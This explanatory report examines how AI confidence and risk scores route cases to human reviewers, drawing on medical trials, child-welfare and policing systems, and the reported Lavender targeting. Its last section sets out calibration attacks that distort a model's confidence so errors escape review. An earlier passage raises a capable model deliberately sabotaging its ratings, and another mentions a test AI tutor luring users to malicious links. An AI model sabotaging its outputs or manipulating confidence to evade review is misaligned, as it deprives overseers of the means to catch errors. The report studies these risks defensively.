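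The type of task explains much of the difference between these results. On Xu and colleagues' web-research questions, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain as in the DeepMind study, although this was only three of 180 questions. People without special training can look up a fact when the AI is unsure of it, but they can't do much with an expert-level chemistry problem, however long they spend on it. All of Xu and colleagues' participants were laypeople, so specialists might have gained more from routing on the science questions.

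The number of possible answers also matters. DeepMind's fact-checker had to choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate", so at its lowest confidence it was little better than chance, and people could beat it without being very accurate themselves. Many of Xu and colleagues' questions had several options or required a written answer. A very unsure model that gets 38% of such questions right may still do better than a layperson.

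The AI also had a larger lead in the second study, where it beat the majority of people by 19 points overall, compared with 7 points in DeepMind's. Xu and colleagues tested their thresholds on separate questions, which is stricter than DeepMind's approach. But a wide range of thresholds worked for DeepMind, which suggests that the stricter test explains little of the difference.

Showing people the AI's work had similar effects in both studies. On the low-confidence questions, Xu and colleagues showed some people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with explanations. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, with most of the gain on questions the AI got right. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

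In another version, GPT-5-mini divided each question into smaller ones and asked people the ones it was unsure about. This helped with web research, but the final answer was wrong for all 17 test conversations that might involve deception. In one of them, an AI tutor tried to get its user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

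Confidence may be the wrong basis for routing such conversations. In the AI tutor set, people tended to catch attempts at social manipulation that the model missed, such as a tutor trying to obtain a researcher's email address, while the model tended to catch technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest sending each type of threat to either people or the model, depending on which detects it better. They have not tested this rule, and the set contained only 100 conversations.

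### Routing medical images

Earlier medical studies found larger gains, mostly by combining past readings with AI scores. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) compared ways of dividing up chest X-rays from patients who might have a severe form of lung failure. The AI alone was right 84.7% of the time and physicians alone 80.8%. Accuracy was 86.9% when the AI went first and handed its low-confidence cases to physicians, and 82.4% when physicians went first and handed the cases they were unsure about to the AI. The ranges of uncertainty around these figures overlap. When the AI went first, it could decide up to 79% of cases.

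*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) presents a more general method called CoDoC. It needs only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. From these it estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right at each possible score. It then sends a new case to a clinician if it estimates that clinicians are more likely to be right at that case's score.

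CoDoC smooths these estimates so that a few unusual cases cannot determine the rule. This matters in medicine because a hospital may have thousands of past scans but only a few dozen that show cancer. Many thresholds can then fit the past cases equally well but perform differently on new ones. With plenty of data, CoDoC and a simple search for thresholds gave nearly identical results.

In a simulation with British breast-screening records, CoDoC detected cancer as well as the usual two readers while reducing the average number of human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports a similar reduction for a later system that grades liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early scarring. The combined system reduced the need for radiologists'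 assessments by 74% to 92%.

Dvijotham and colleagues' results on tuberculosis reveal more about the limits of routing. The team used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, half to develop the rules and half to test them. Five commercial AI systems and a group of three radiologists had assessed who needed a laboratory test. All five systems were more accurate than the radiologists, but routing still improved three of them. It added between 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points to the share of people without tuberculosis who were correctly cleared, without missing significantly more cases. A radiologist had to read about one X-ray in three or four.

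The two strongest systems did not improve. To find out whether a better rule could have helped them, the researchers let CoDoC choose up to ten separate ranges of scores to send to radiologists, using the test cases themselves, which a fair test would not allow. Even then, the best possible result was very close to that of the AI alone. A rule based only on these systems' scores could therefore have improved the results very little, because there was no range of scores in which the radiologists did much better than the AI.

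### When machines overtake their reviewers

As a machine improves, it makes fewer errors for people to correct and becomes harder to beat on the cases where it is unsure. If DeepMind's fact-checker had been right on 71.3% of the 280 routed sentences, as people were, routing them to people would not have improved accuracy, even though about 80 of the machine's verdicts would still have been wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold for review could isolate a smaller group of sentences on which people still did better, but the possible gain shrinks with the size of the group.

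Reviewers can improve too, as DeepMind's practised raters did, so a threshold that suits one model and one group of reviewers may not suit the next. To update the threshold, an organisation needs recent cases that both the model and the reviewers have judged. If reviewers see only low-confidence cases, the organisation cannot tell whether the model has become less accurate above the threshold. Sending reviewers a random sample of high-confidence cases would let it check, and would also give them some chance of seeing errors that an attacker had hidden by raising the model's score.

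To work out which cases people should review, the organisation also needs to know the right answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* warns that these will become harder to obtain as models approach the level of the experts who supply them. When an expert and a better machine disagree, the expert's opinion no longer reliably shows which of them is wrong.

The DeepMind researchers argue that people should stay involved even if AI raters become more accurate, partly because a capable model might deliberately sabotage its ratings. Routing by the model's own confidence offers little protection against this, because in their system a model that gave the same false verdict in every run would score 100%, and no person would review the case.

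## Evidence from systems in use

Hospitals, welfare agencies, police forces and, according to press reports, at least one army use scores to decide whom to examine, protect or pursue. Records of these systems show what overseers do when they have a full caseload and a mistake can be fatal. Most of the scores measure risk or similarity, not the system's confidence that it is right. Overseers face a similar problem with either kind of score, because they must judge whether to follow it or treat the case as an exception.

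| System | What the score measures | Who sees it | What a high score triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara, breast screening in Sweden | Suspicion of cancer in a mammogram, ranked from 1 to 10 | Radiologists | A second reader |
| Family Screening Tool, Allegheny County, US | Likelihood that a child will be removed from home or reported again, from 1 to 20 | Hotline staff | An investigation, unless a supervisor agrees to close the case |
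| VioGén, Spain | Risk of further violence against a woman, in levels | Police, and sometimes judges | Police protection |
| Police face recognition, US and UK | Similarity between two images of faces | Police officers | Further investigation, and sometimes an arrest |
| Lavender, Israel, as reported | Incriminating features in data about a person | Intelligence officers | Possible selection as a target |

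Researchers tested the Swedish system in a randomised trial. The evidence on the other four is observational.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries have too few radiologists. The Swedish trial tested whether a risk score could identify which mammograms need a second reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure and the interim results for the first 80,000 women.

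Software called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each one with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score and, if it was 8 or above, could turn on marks highlighting suspicious areas after first reading the image without them. They had instructions to call back the women with the highest 1% of scores for further tests, except for obvious false alarms. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

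The scale only ranks mammograms, because the developers set it so that about a tenth would receive each score. The interim results show how much cancer the radiologists found at different scores.

| Score | Readers | Mammograms | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

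Radiologists found cancer in only about 7% of the mammograms that scored 10 out of 10, so that score does not mean cancer is nearly certain. Even among the 490 mammograms with the highest scores, they found it in 28%. Because cancer is so rare in screening, the highest-scoring cases are both the riskiest and the most uncertain. One threshold is therefore enough here, although a risk score usually needs two.

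*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results for about 106,000 women. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, a statistically significant difference. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

The trial mainly measured interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a 12% reduction. The uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the reduction could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers, and the result was within that limit.

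The drop in workload was much clearer. In the interim results, radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (46,345 compared with 83,231).

The rise in detection at screening was larger than the fall in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. According to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), radiologists found 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. Interval cancer rates imply about 82 cases with AI and 93 without it, a difference of 11. Some of the additional cancers found with AI might have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Lång and colleagues had already raised the second possibility because the AI group had more cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue. Results from later screening rounds should show how many of the extra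 detections were useful.

Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores, hoping to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to call back fewer women with low scores, which would reduce false alarms, and more women with high scores, which would reduce missed cancers. The rate of false alarms was 1.5% in both groups, so the scores did not lead radiologists to call back more healthy women overall. The radiologists also kept using their own judgment. Despite the instruction, they called back only 189 of the 490 women with the highest scores, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. The interim analysis came too early to count cancers that appeared later among the other 301.

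These results are more encouraging than those from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, in which radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities came no closer to the specialists' opinion. But the Swedish trial assigned the second reader by score, displayed the score and marked suspicious areas, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from each change.

The trial also involved only one AI product and 16 radiologists at one unit, most of them experienced. A radiologist had to read about 5,000 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 to find one cancer, which would take 100 hours at the pace of 50 an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. Detection held up during the trial, but they warn that people could over-rely on the AI over time if studies show it to be safe. They recommend that any hospital using such a system monitor its performance.

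### A fault in child-welfare scores

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. A statistical model calculates the score from public records, including those on earlier welfare cases, criminal justice and behavioural health, and staff see the highest score for any child in the case. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the system flags the case for investigation and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

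After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of this information. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The error created an experiment that no researcher could ethically have planned on real reports of child abuse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

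Staff had clearly begun to use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but they selected them differently. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the cases that a correct score would have flagged, up from 58%.

But they did not follow the scores blindly. They investigated only 66% of the cases with a displayed flag, although closing a flagged case required a supervisor's approval. When the flag was a mistake, the share fell to 57%.

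Staff were better at noticing when the displayed score understated the danger than when it overstated it. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. When a correct score would have flagged a case, they were about as likely to investigate it whether the displayed score was right or far too low. Scores that were too high made little difference to how often they investigated, except at the top of the scale.

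The investigation results suggest that the staff's choices were reasonable. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. But the social worker who made that decision may have relied on the same family history as the hotline employee, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

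De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the workplace helped:

- Staff heard the original call and could open the records themselves, where the information was correct even if the score's inputs were not.
- They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New employees who have always had a score might not do as well.
- The tool gave no explanation and did not list the values it had used. Showing those values might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have discouraged staff from opening the original records.

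The study could not test which of these mattered. It also measured errors against the score the tool should have produced, which is itself only an estimate of danger. Staff could also have recognised a family's troubling history from the records without realising that the score was wrong.

Even so, this result is better than those of most of the laboratory experiments. The hotline staff had a separate source of information, while participants in the experiments usually had only the case and the AI's answer, so they had nothing else to consult when both were misleading.

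De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention a study of Maryland judges who received wrong sentencing recommendations because people had made errors in calculating them. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. People may therefore resist some errors more than others, depending on which mistakes they fear.

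### Domestic-violence ratings in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a current or former partner, a police officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions about the case in a software system called VioGén, which converts the answers into a risk level. When The New York Times published *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), the levels ran from negligible to extreme. Women with high ratings received police patrols or even round-the-clock protection, while those with low ratings mainly received follow-up calls.

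Officials told the newspaper that police can overrule the rating but accept it about 95% of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces this figure to a 2014 study, so it may describe what police did more than a decade ago.

A high acceptance rate does not by itself prove over-reliance. Officers fill in the questionnaire, so their judgment can influence the rating before they consider changing it. If the ratings were nearly always right, accepting 95% of them would be sensible. To judge the officers, researchers would need to know how often officers were right to change a rating and how often they were right to accept one. The New York Times reports that the government has not released comprehensive data on how well the system works.

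The best-known evidence against VioGén comes from The New York Times, which examined judicial reports on 98 women who were later killed and found that 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk. Those 55 were 56% of the women killed, but about 83% of all active cases had low ratings. If both figures described the same population, women with higher ratings would have been almost four times as likely to be killed as women with lower ones. The ratings therefore seem to help distinguish higher risk from lower risk, even though more than half of the women killed were in the group that received the least protection.

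This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different years. Police protection may also have prevented some killings of women rated as high risk, which would make the ratings look less accurate than they were. Any score that triggers help has this problem. Laboratory experiments avoid it because nothing the participants do can change the right answer.

Spain's Interior Ministry similarly told The New York Times that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. It added that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. The ministry says about 0.03% of the 814,000 women reported as victims since 2007 were killed after an assessment, and that repeat attacks fell from 40% of cases to 15%. It calls VioGén's role in reducing violence an "incontestable fact". But Spain changed its police protocols several times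 during that period, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the fall is due to the ratings.

A psychologist who helped create the system defended the high acceptance rate to ABC News. He said that officers who have used the system for a long time tend to trust it, and that it reduces bias in their judgments. He may be right, but officers' trust would probably also grow if they rarely learned about the system's errors.

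Outside researchers have had little chance to settle the question. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that the organisation offered a free internal audit several times from 2018 and carried out an external one instead. The ministry confirmed to elDiario.es that it had refused access, and dismissed the findings because they rested on only 31 interviews, compared with more than five million assessments. Thirty-one interviews are too few to estimate how often the system fails, but the ministry holds the records that would make a better estimate possible.

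Individual cases show how a rating can go wrong before anyone has to accept or reject it. Lobna Hemid received a low rating in 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack, and he killed her seven weeks later. A police report noted that she was tired and wanted to end the interview. Neighbours who had heard her screams told The New York Times that police had not interviewed them. Another woman was too afraid and ashamed to tell police everything, and she repeatedly received low ratings. Her rating rose to extreme after a specialist lawyer helped her. In both cases someone had the missing information, but an officer had to seek it out.

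Officers can also make a rating less accurate by changing it. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a 2020 judgment in which a Spanish court found that the Interior Ministry had failed to protect a woman. The algorithm had rated her at low risk, and officers lowered the rating one level without making further inquiries. The New York Times describes what appears to be the same case, naming the woman as Stefany González Escarraman, but attributes the lowest rating to VioGén itself. A judge, who was supposed to be a check on the police assessment, then cited the rating as one reason for refusing her a restraining order, and her husband killed her about a month later.

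Spain's Interior Ministry has since replaced the system. Its *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), in force since 30 June 2025, introduced a new version and sets compulsory protection measures for each risk level. The new model drops the lowest level and revises the algorithms, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. These changes should limit the harm from a rating that is too low, whether or not officers have become more willing to change ratings.

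### Face matches and arrests

Police use face recognition to compare an image of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs. The software returns the most similar faces, each with a similarity score. This score measures how alike two images are, so a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that they show the same person.

That chance also depends on the size of the database. Suppose the software gives a score of 93% or more to one in every million pairs of strangers, and police search a database of ten million people. They should expect about ten innocent people to score that high. If the culprit is in the database and scores that high too, then on this evidence alone each of the eleven people has about a one-in-eleven chance of being the culprit. If the culprit is not in the database, the chance is zero for everyone, but the software still returns the ten innocent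 people.

Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida shows what can happen when police give a match score too much weight. Police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a 12-year-old girl. A facial recognition search of security footage returned Dillon, then 51, as a 93% match. He lived some 300 miles away, and police arrested him nine months after the incident, as Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) reports. In his lawsuit, Dillon argues that officers have no way to tell what probability a score of "93%" represents.

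Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports that the sheriff's office that runs the software blames the officers who used it. The office says that a match alone can never be probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, and that the Jacksonville Beach police had agreed to send their officers for training.

Other forces have the same rule. The Orlando police policy, which Right on Crime's *When technology gets it wrong* reproduces, says a result "shall only be considered as an investigative lead". Under such a policy, even the highest similarity score can't justify an arrest without enough other evidence. Police have repeatedly made arrests without it. A Washington Post investigation, which the AI Incident Database summarises, found officers who treated the software's suggestions as facts, and one report that called an uncorroborated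 result a "100% match". The investigation concluded that basic police work, such as checking alibis, would probably have cleared most of the people wrongly arrested.

In a similar British case, police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary in Milton Keynes. His lawyer, Gould (2026), lists the evidence he says they ignored in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*. Choudhury lived more than 100 miles away and had no convictions. His police photograph was more than four years old and was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. This is one side's account, but police could have checked each of these facts without technical knowledge.

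Some police do look for confirmation, but they choose a kind that the software has already influenced. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* explains that officers often put the matched person's photograph in a line-up with others who look less like the suspect. The witness naturally picks the closest likeness, but the software selected that person for the same resemblance, so the witness's choice adds much less evidence than the police suppose. The group says tainted line-ups led to at least seven wrongful arrests.

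Counts of these arrests vary. The Washington Post reported at least eight in the United States in early 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine by March 2026, and the ACLU of Georgia counts more than a dozen. These are minimum figures, because an arrest is counted only if someone discovers and reports the software's role. They also can't be turned into an error rate without knowing how many searches police made and how many led to a correct arrest. The cases do show that a written policy and a human check can fail even when both are in place.

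### Reports on target ratings in Gaza

The least certain evidence concerns a military system called Lavender. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, reported that the Israeli army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, with little human oversight. According to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, the system gave people with several incriminating features a high rating, which made them potential targets. Officers reportedly did not have to examine the underlying intelligence or ask why the system had marked someone. Internal checks reportedly found that at least 10% of those marked had no apparent connection with Hamas.

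One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp". He said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man. If this is accurate, the check could reveal that the system had selected a woman, but not that it had selected a man who had nothing to do with Hamas. Checking all 37,000 names that the system reportedly produced would take one person about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, compared with 37,000 hours at one hour each.

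The Israeli military rejects this account. It denies using AI to identify militants, and a spokesman said Lavender helps to collect and analyse information about targets (UPI, 2024). The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes a military statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law.

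The military and the sources contradict each other about what Lavender does, but only partly about the checks. The military describes what analysts are required to do, while the sources describe what they say happened early in the war. Both accounts of the checks could be true if officers under pressure failed to follow the rule, as police did in several of the face-recognition cases.

Outsiders cannot settle the question from the published evidence. The Washington Times (2024) notes that Abraham relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. Anonymity is understandable when speaking openly could lead to prosecution, but it prevents readers from judging what each officer could have seen or whether the six were typical. The Guardian's similar report is not separate confirmation, because Abraham gave the newspaper the same six officers' accounts.

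A later Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, drew on documents and more than a dozen people, many of them also anonymous. It supports the broader claim that automation made it easier to generate many targets quickly. Neither investigation provides the records needed to check the 20-second reviews or the 10% error rate. These figures are allegations, and they are much weaker evidence than the Allegheny data, which let researchers compare each displayed score with the decision that followed.

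### Pressure on people who overrule a score

In most experiments, participants can reject the AI's advice on one case without affecting the next, but organisations have limited staff, so one decision can affect other cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the share of reports that Allegheny County investigated stayed at about 45% because the agency investigates as many as its resources allow. An employee who sends a low-scoring family for investigation may therefore prevent another family from being investigated.

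The same pressure exists in Spain. A police commander in Seville told The New York Times that about 20 new cases arrive every day, and a police union said some officers are responsible for more than 100 women. An officer who raises a rating commits colleagues to protection measures they may not have the staff to provide. An officer can accept a low rating without further work, but checking it could mean visiting neighbours or a school. Participants in an experiment that presents all the evidence on one screen don't have to do this extra work.

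Rules can also make it harder to disagree with the system in one direction than in the other. Allegheny County requires a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case but not to investigate an unflagged one. The Swedish radiologists had instructions to call back women with the highest scores but none to clear women with the lowest. Such rules make sense if missing a case is worse than a false alarm. But they also make the system's false alarms harder to overrule, which may be one reason hotline staff still investigated 57% of the wrongly flagged cases.

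Blame is harder to observe than approval rules, and most of the evidence about it is opinion. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén and similar police work, told The New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing a case. Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences decisions, thinks people get the blame when the system fails, on the grounds that they should have monitored it properly. An officer could reasonably fear blame for either accepting a rating or changing it, and the safer choice would depend on which decisions superiors examine. If they ask for reasons only when someone changes a rating, accepting it is easier. If they review every serious failure, including those where the officer accepted the rating, officers have more reason to look for evidence against it.

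Earlier research fits this reasoning. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which accountability to others reduced automation bias, while time pressure and complex tasks may have increased over-reliance. Agudo suggests that people record their own decision before they see the system's. Doing so did not protect doctors in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound trial, but those doctors had only a recording to judge. An officer who had to record a judgment first might have to gather more information, though this has not been tested in the evidence from Spain.

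The overseer usually has no say in the threshold, although it determines much of the workload. In the Swedish trial, the researchers decided that only mammograms scoring 10 would get a second reader. If they had set the threshold at 8, the 6,351 mammograms that scored 8 or 9 in the interim results would also have needed a second reading. The workload would have fallen by about 37% instead of 44%, and the extra readings might have found more cancers, though how many is unknown. A radiologist looking at a single image cannot choose the threshold, because the choice depends on how many radiologists the hospital has and how it weighs a missed cancer against extra work.

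In war, the choice of threshold determines how many people an army treats as targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says the Israeli military probably has a threshold for when a strike is warranted, and argues that human involvement may matter most in setting it. A high threshold would reduce the number of civilians killed through mistaken identity, while a low one could make a campaign "effectively indiscriminate". Lowering the threshold also gives reviewers more names to check, so they have less time for each unless the army adds reviewers.

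## Attacks that change a model's confidence

The wrong child-welfare scores in Allegheny County came from faulty database queries, but people can also distort a score on purpose. In a calibration attack, someone alters an input, or the model itself, so that the model gives the same answer with a different confidence score. Accuracy checks don't detect the attack, because the answers have not changed. But people can no longer use the score to find the cases that need their attention.

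Let $F(x)$ be the model's answer to an input $x$, and $z(x)$ its confidence in that answer. An attacker who wants the model to look too sure seeks an alteration $\delta$ that achieves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} z(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(x+\delta)=F(x)$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the alteration small, and in a photograph the alteration can be too slight for a person to see. An attacker who wants the model to look unsure minimises $z$ instead. The condition on the right distinguishes calibration attacks from ordinary adversarial attacks, which try to change the answer.

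Researchers carried out the attacks described here on test models.

### Reversing the order of the scores

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) demonstrated an early attack that lowered an image classifier's confidence when it was right and raised it when it was wrong. In one example, the classifier had high confidence when it correctly recognised a tank and low confidence when it mistook a pair of binoculars for one. After the attack, its confidence was higher for the binoculars than for the tank.

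Under the strongest attack on one classifier, about 20% of its most confident predictions were wrong. In the theoretical worst case, an attacker makes a classifier more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one. If that classifier gets 22% of images wrong, an organisation that accepts only the most confident 22% of its answers will accept only errors.

Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker could try to bankrupt the lender by raising the model's confidence in applicants who will default. The lender would not detect this by monitoring the model's accuracy, because the accuracy would not drop.

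These attacks need smaller alterations than ordinary attacks because they don't have to change the model's answer. They can also succeed partially, since moving even one wrong answer above a right one makes the confidence ranking worse. They have worked on several kinds of confidence score, including scores averaged over several models. Their main weakness is that the attacker has to know which of the model's answers are right. This is difficult when the inputs are thousands of strangers' photographs, but easy when the attacker is submitting a claim they know to be false.

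### Four kinds of false confidence

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, compared four forms of attack:

- An underconfidence attack lowers every score as far as possible without changing the answer.
- An overconfidence attack raises every score.
- A maximum miscalibration attack lowers the scores of right answers and raises those of wrong ones.
- A random confidence attack moves each score towards a randomly chosen value, so the scores look less extreme but mean very little.

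The table gives results for one type of image classifier, ResNet-50, which was right on 88.1% of images of everyday objects and 97.2% of German traffic signs. The attacker could see the classifier's outputs but not its internal workings. Calibration error is in percentage points.

| Attack | Objects: average confidence | Objects: calibration error | Signs: average confidence | Signs: calibration error |
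|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 5.2 | 98.0% | 1.9 |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 54.0 | 59.1% | 39.6 |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 12.4 | 99.8% | 2.9 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 60.6 | 59.7% | 41.9 |
| Random confidence | 51.4% | 55.8 | 59.9% | 39.9 |

The highest calibration error an attacker could cause is $1-q/K$, where $q$ is the model's accuracy and $K$ is the number of possible answers. This happens when the model has 100% confidence in every wrong answer and only slightly more than $1/K$ in every right answer, the minimum for an answer to be its top choice. For the objects, which have 100 categories, the highest error would be about 99 points. The measured attacks fell short partly because the researchers limited the number of attempts.

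The overconfidence attack looks mild in the table only because calibration error is a poor measure of its harm. A model that is right 97% of the time but assigns 100% confidence to every prediction has a calibration error of just three points. On a third set of images, the attack even reduced calibration error, from 3.5 to 2.8 points.

The average confidence score on the objects is 99.6%, so fewer than 4% of the images can score below 90%. The classifier gets about 12% of the images wrong, so if an organisation reviewed only those scoring below 90%, it would still miss at least two thirds of the errors.

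Raising a confidence score takes more attempts than lowering it. For objects the classifier scored at about 90%, lowering the score by ten points took 8.5 attempts on average, while raising it by the same amount took 36.5. Attacks on larger models took more attempts, but those models were not clearly safer once the attack was complete.

### Detecting and repairing the damage

Security researchers have built detectors for altered images. Obadinma and colleagues tested three of them by measuring how often each ranked an altered image as more suspicious than an ordinary one. A detector that guesses at random would score 0.5.

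An organisation can't assume that a detector that works against conventional attacks will also work against calibration attacks. On the object images, one detector scored a perfect 1.00 against a conventional attack that changes the answer, but only 0.52 against the overconfidence version of the same attack. Another detector dropped from nearly 1.00 to 0.78. Detection was sometimes much easier when the attacker used full knowledge of the model's internal workings. On traffic signs, the first detector scored at least 0.94 against all the calibration attacks of this kind in the comparison.

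The researchers also tested defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. These are the results for the classifier of everyday objects:

| Defence | Accuracy | Calibration error before attack | Calibration error after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 5.2 | 60.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 3.4 | 64.3 |
| Training on conventional attacks | 79.0% | 3.5 | 43.1 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 4.8 | 50.4 |
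| Adversarial Attack Against Attackers | 88.0% | 3.8 | 22.5 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 5.1 | 21.8 |

Temperature scaling, a standard way to recalibrate a model, improved the scores before the attack but did not protect them from it. Training on attacked images helped somewhat but reduced accuracy. The two most effective defences in the table adjust the scores after the model has computed them.

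Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues introduced, moves low scores into a narrower, higher range. This reduces calibration error because an accurate model is usually right even when an attack has lowered its confidence. But rescaling does not restore the scores' original order. If an attacker has given wrong answers higher scores than right ones, a reviewer who starts with the lowest scores will still see the right answers first. Low calibration error after this defence is therefore weak evidence that an organisation can use the scores for routing.

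The team also tried three models from a public ranking of the classifiers that best resist conventional attacks. Their calibration error rose by only 2 to 11 points under attack, but it started at 14 to 19 points, and the models were right on only 62% to 69% of the images.

### Guarantees about the worst case

A defence that withstands known attacks may still fail against a better one. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) therefore calculates how bad calibration could become under any alteration to the input up to a given size.

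The first tests used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One attack raised a classifier's calibration error from 3.7 to 47.2 points without changing any of its answers. For a classifier trained to resist conventional attacks, an alteration of the same size raised the error from 9.0 to as much as 13.5 points. Another variant reduced the first classifier's calibration error to 1.1 points, so anyone monitoring that figure would have seen an apparent improvement.

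The guarantees depend on a technique called Gaussian smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and combines the model's answers. For each image, this gives a size of alteration that cannot change the answer, and limits within which the confidence must stay. Let $l_n$ and $u_n$ be the lower and upper limits for image $n$, and let $c_n$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The worst an attacker can do is push every right answer down to its lower limit and every wrong answer up to its upper limit:

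$$\text{worst Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl[c_n(1-l_n)^2+(1-c_n)\,u_n^2\Bigr]$$

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, so lower is better. Suppose the model gives an answer at 80% confidence, and no permitted alteration can move this below 60% or above 90%. The answer's contribution to the Brier score can then rise from 0.04 to at most 0.16 if the answer is right, and from 0.64 to at most 0.81 if it is wrong.

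Only the Brier score has an exact bound. Calibration error is harder to bound because a small change can move an answer into a different confidence bin. Emde and colleagues use a numerical search to find the arrangement with the largest calibration error. The search found larger errors than two simpler methods, but it is approximate, so the true worst case could be larger.

On small images from ten categories, the estimated worst-case calibration error was about 11 points for the smallest alterations in the researchers' main comparison and 56 points for alterations twenty times as large. Training the model on calibration attacks reduced these errors to about 10 and 47 points. On ImageNet, the improvement was marginal.

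A worst case of 47 points still leaves an overseer with very little to rely on. The guarantee also covers only small changes to the input, so it does not protect against someone who replaces the model or edits the score before it reaches the screen.

### Attacks on the confidence a language model states

An attacker can manipulate a language model's stated confidence by changing the text the model reads. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower stated confidence without changing the meaning of the question. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with some tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, all of which are now old models.

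One attack replaced, swapped or removed words in the question. It lowered average stated confidence by 7.6 percentage points in the two main models and 4.8 points in GPT-4o. These averages include many questions on which the attack had no effect. On the questions where it did lower confidence, the average drop was about 18 points in the main models and 11 in GPT-4o.

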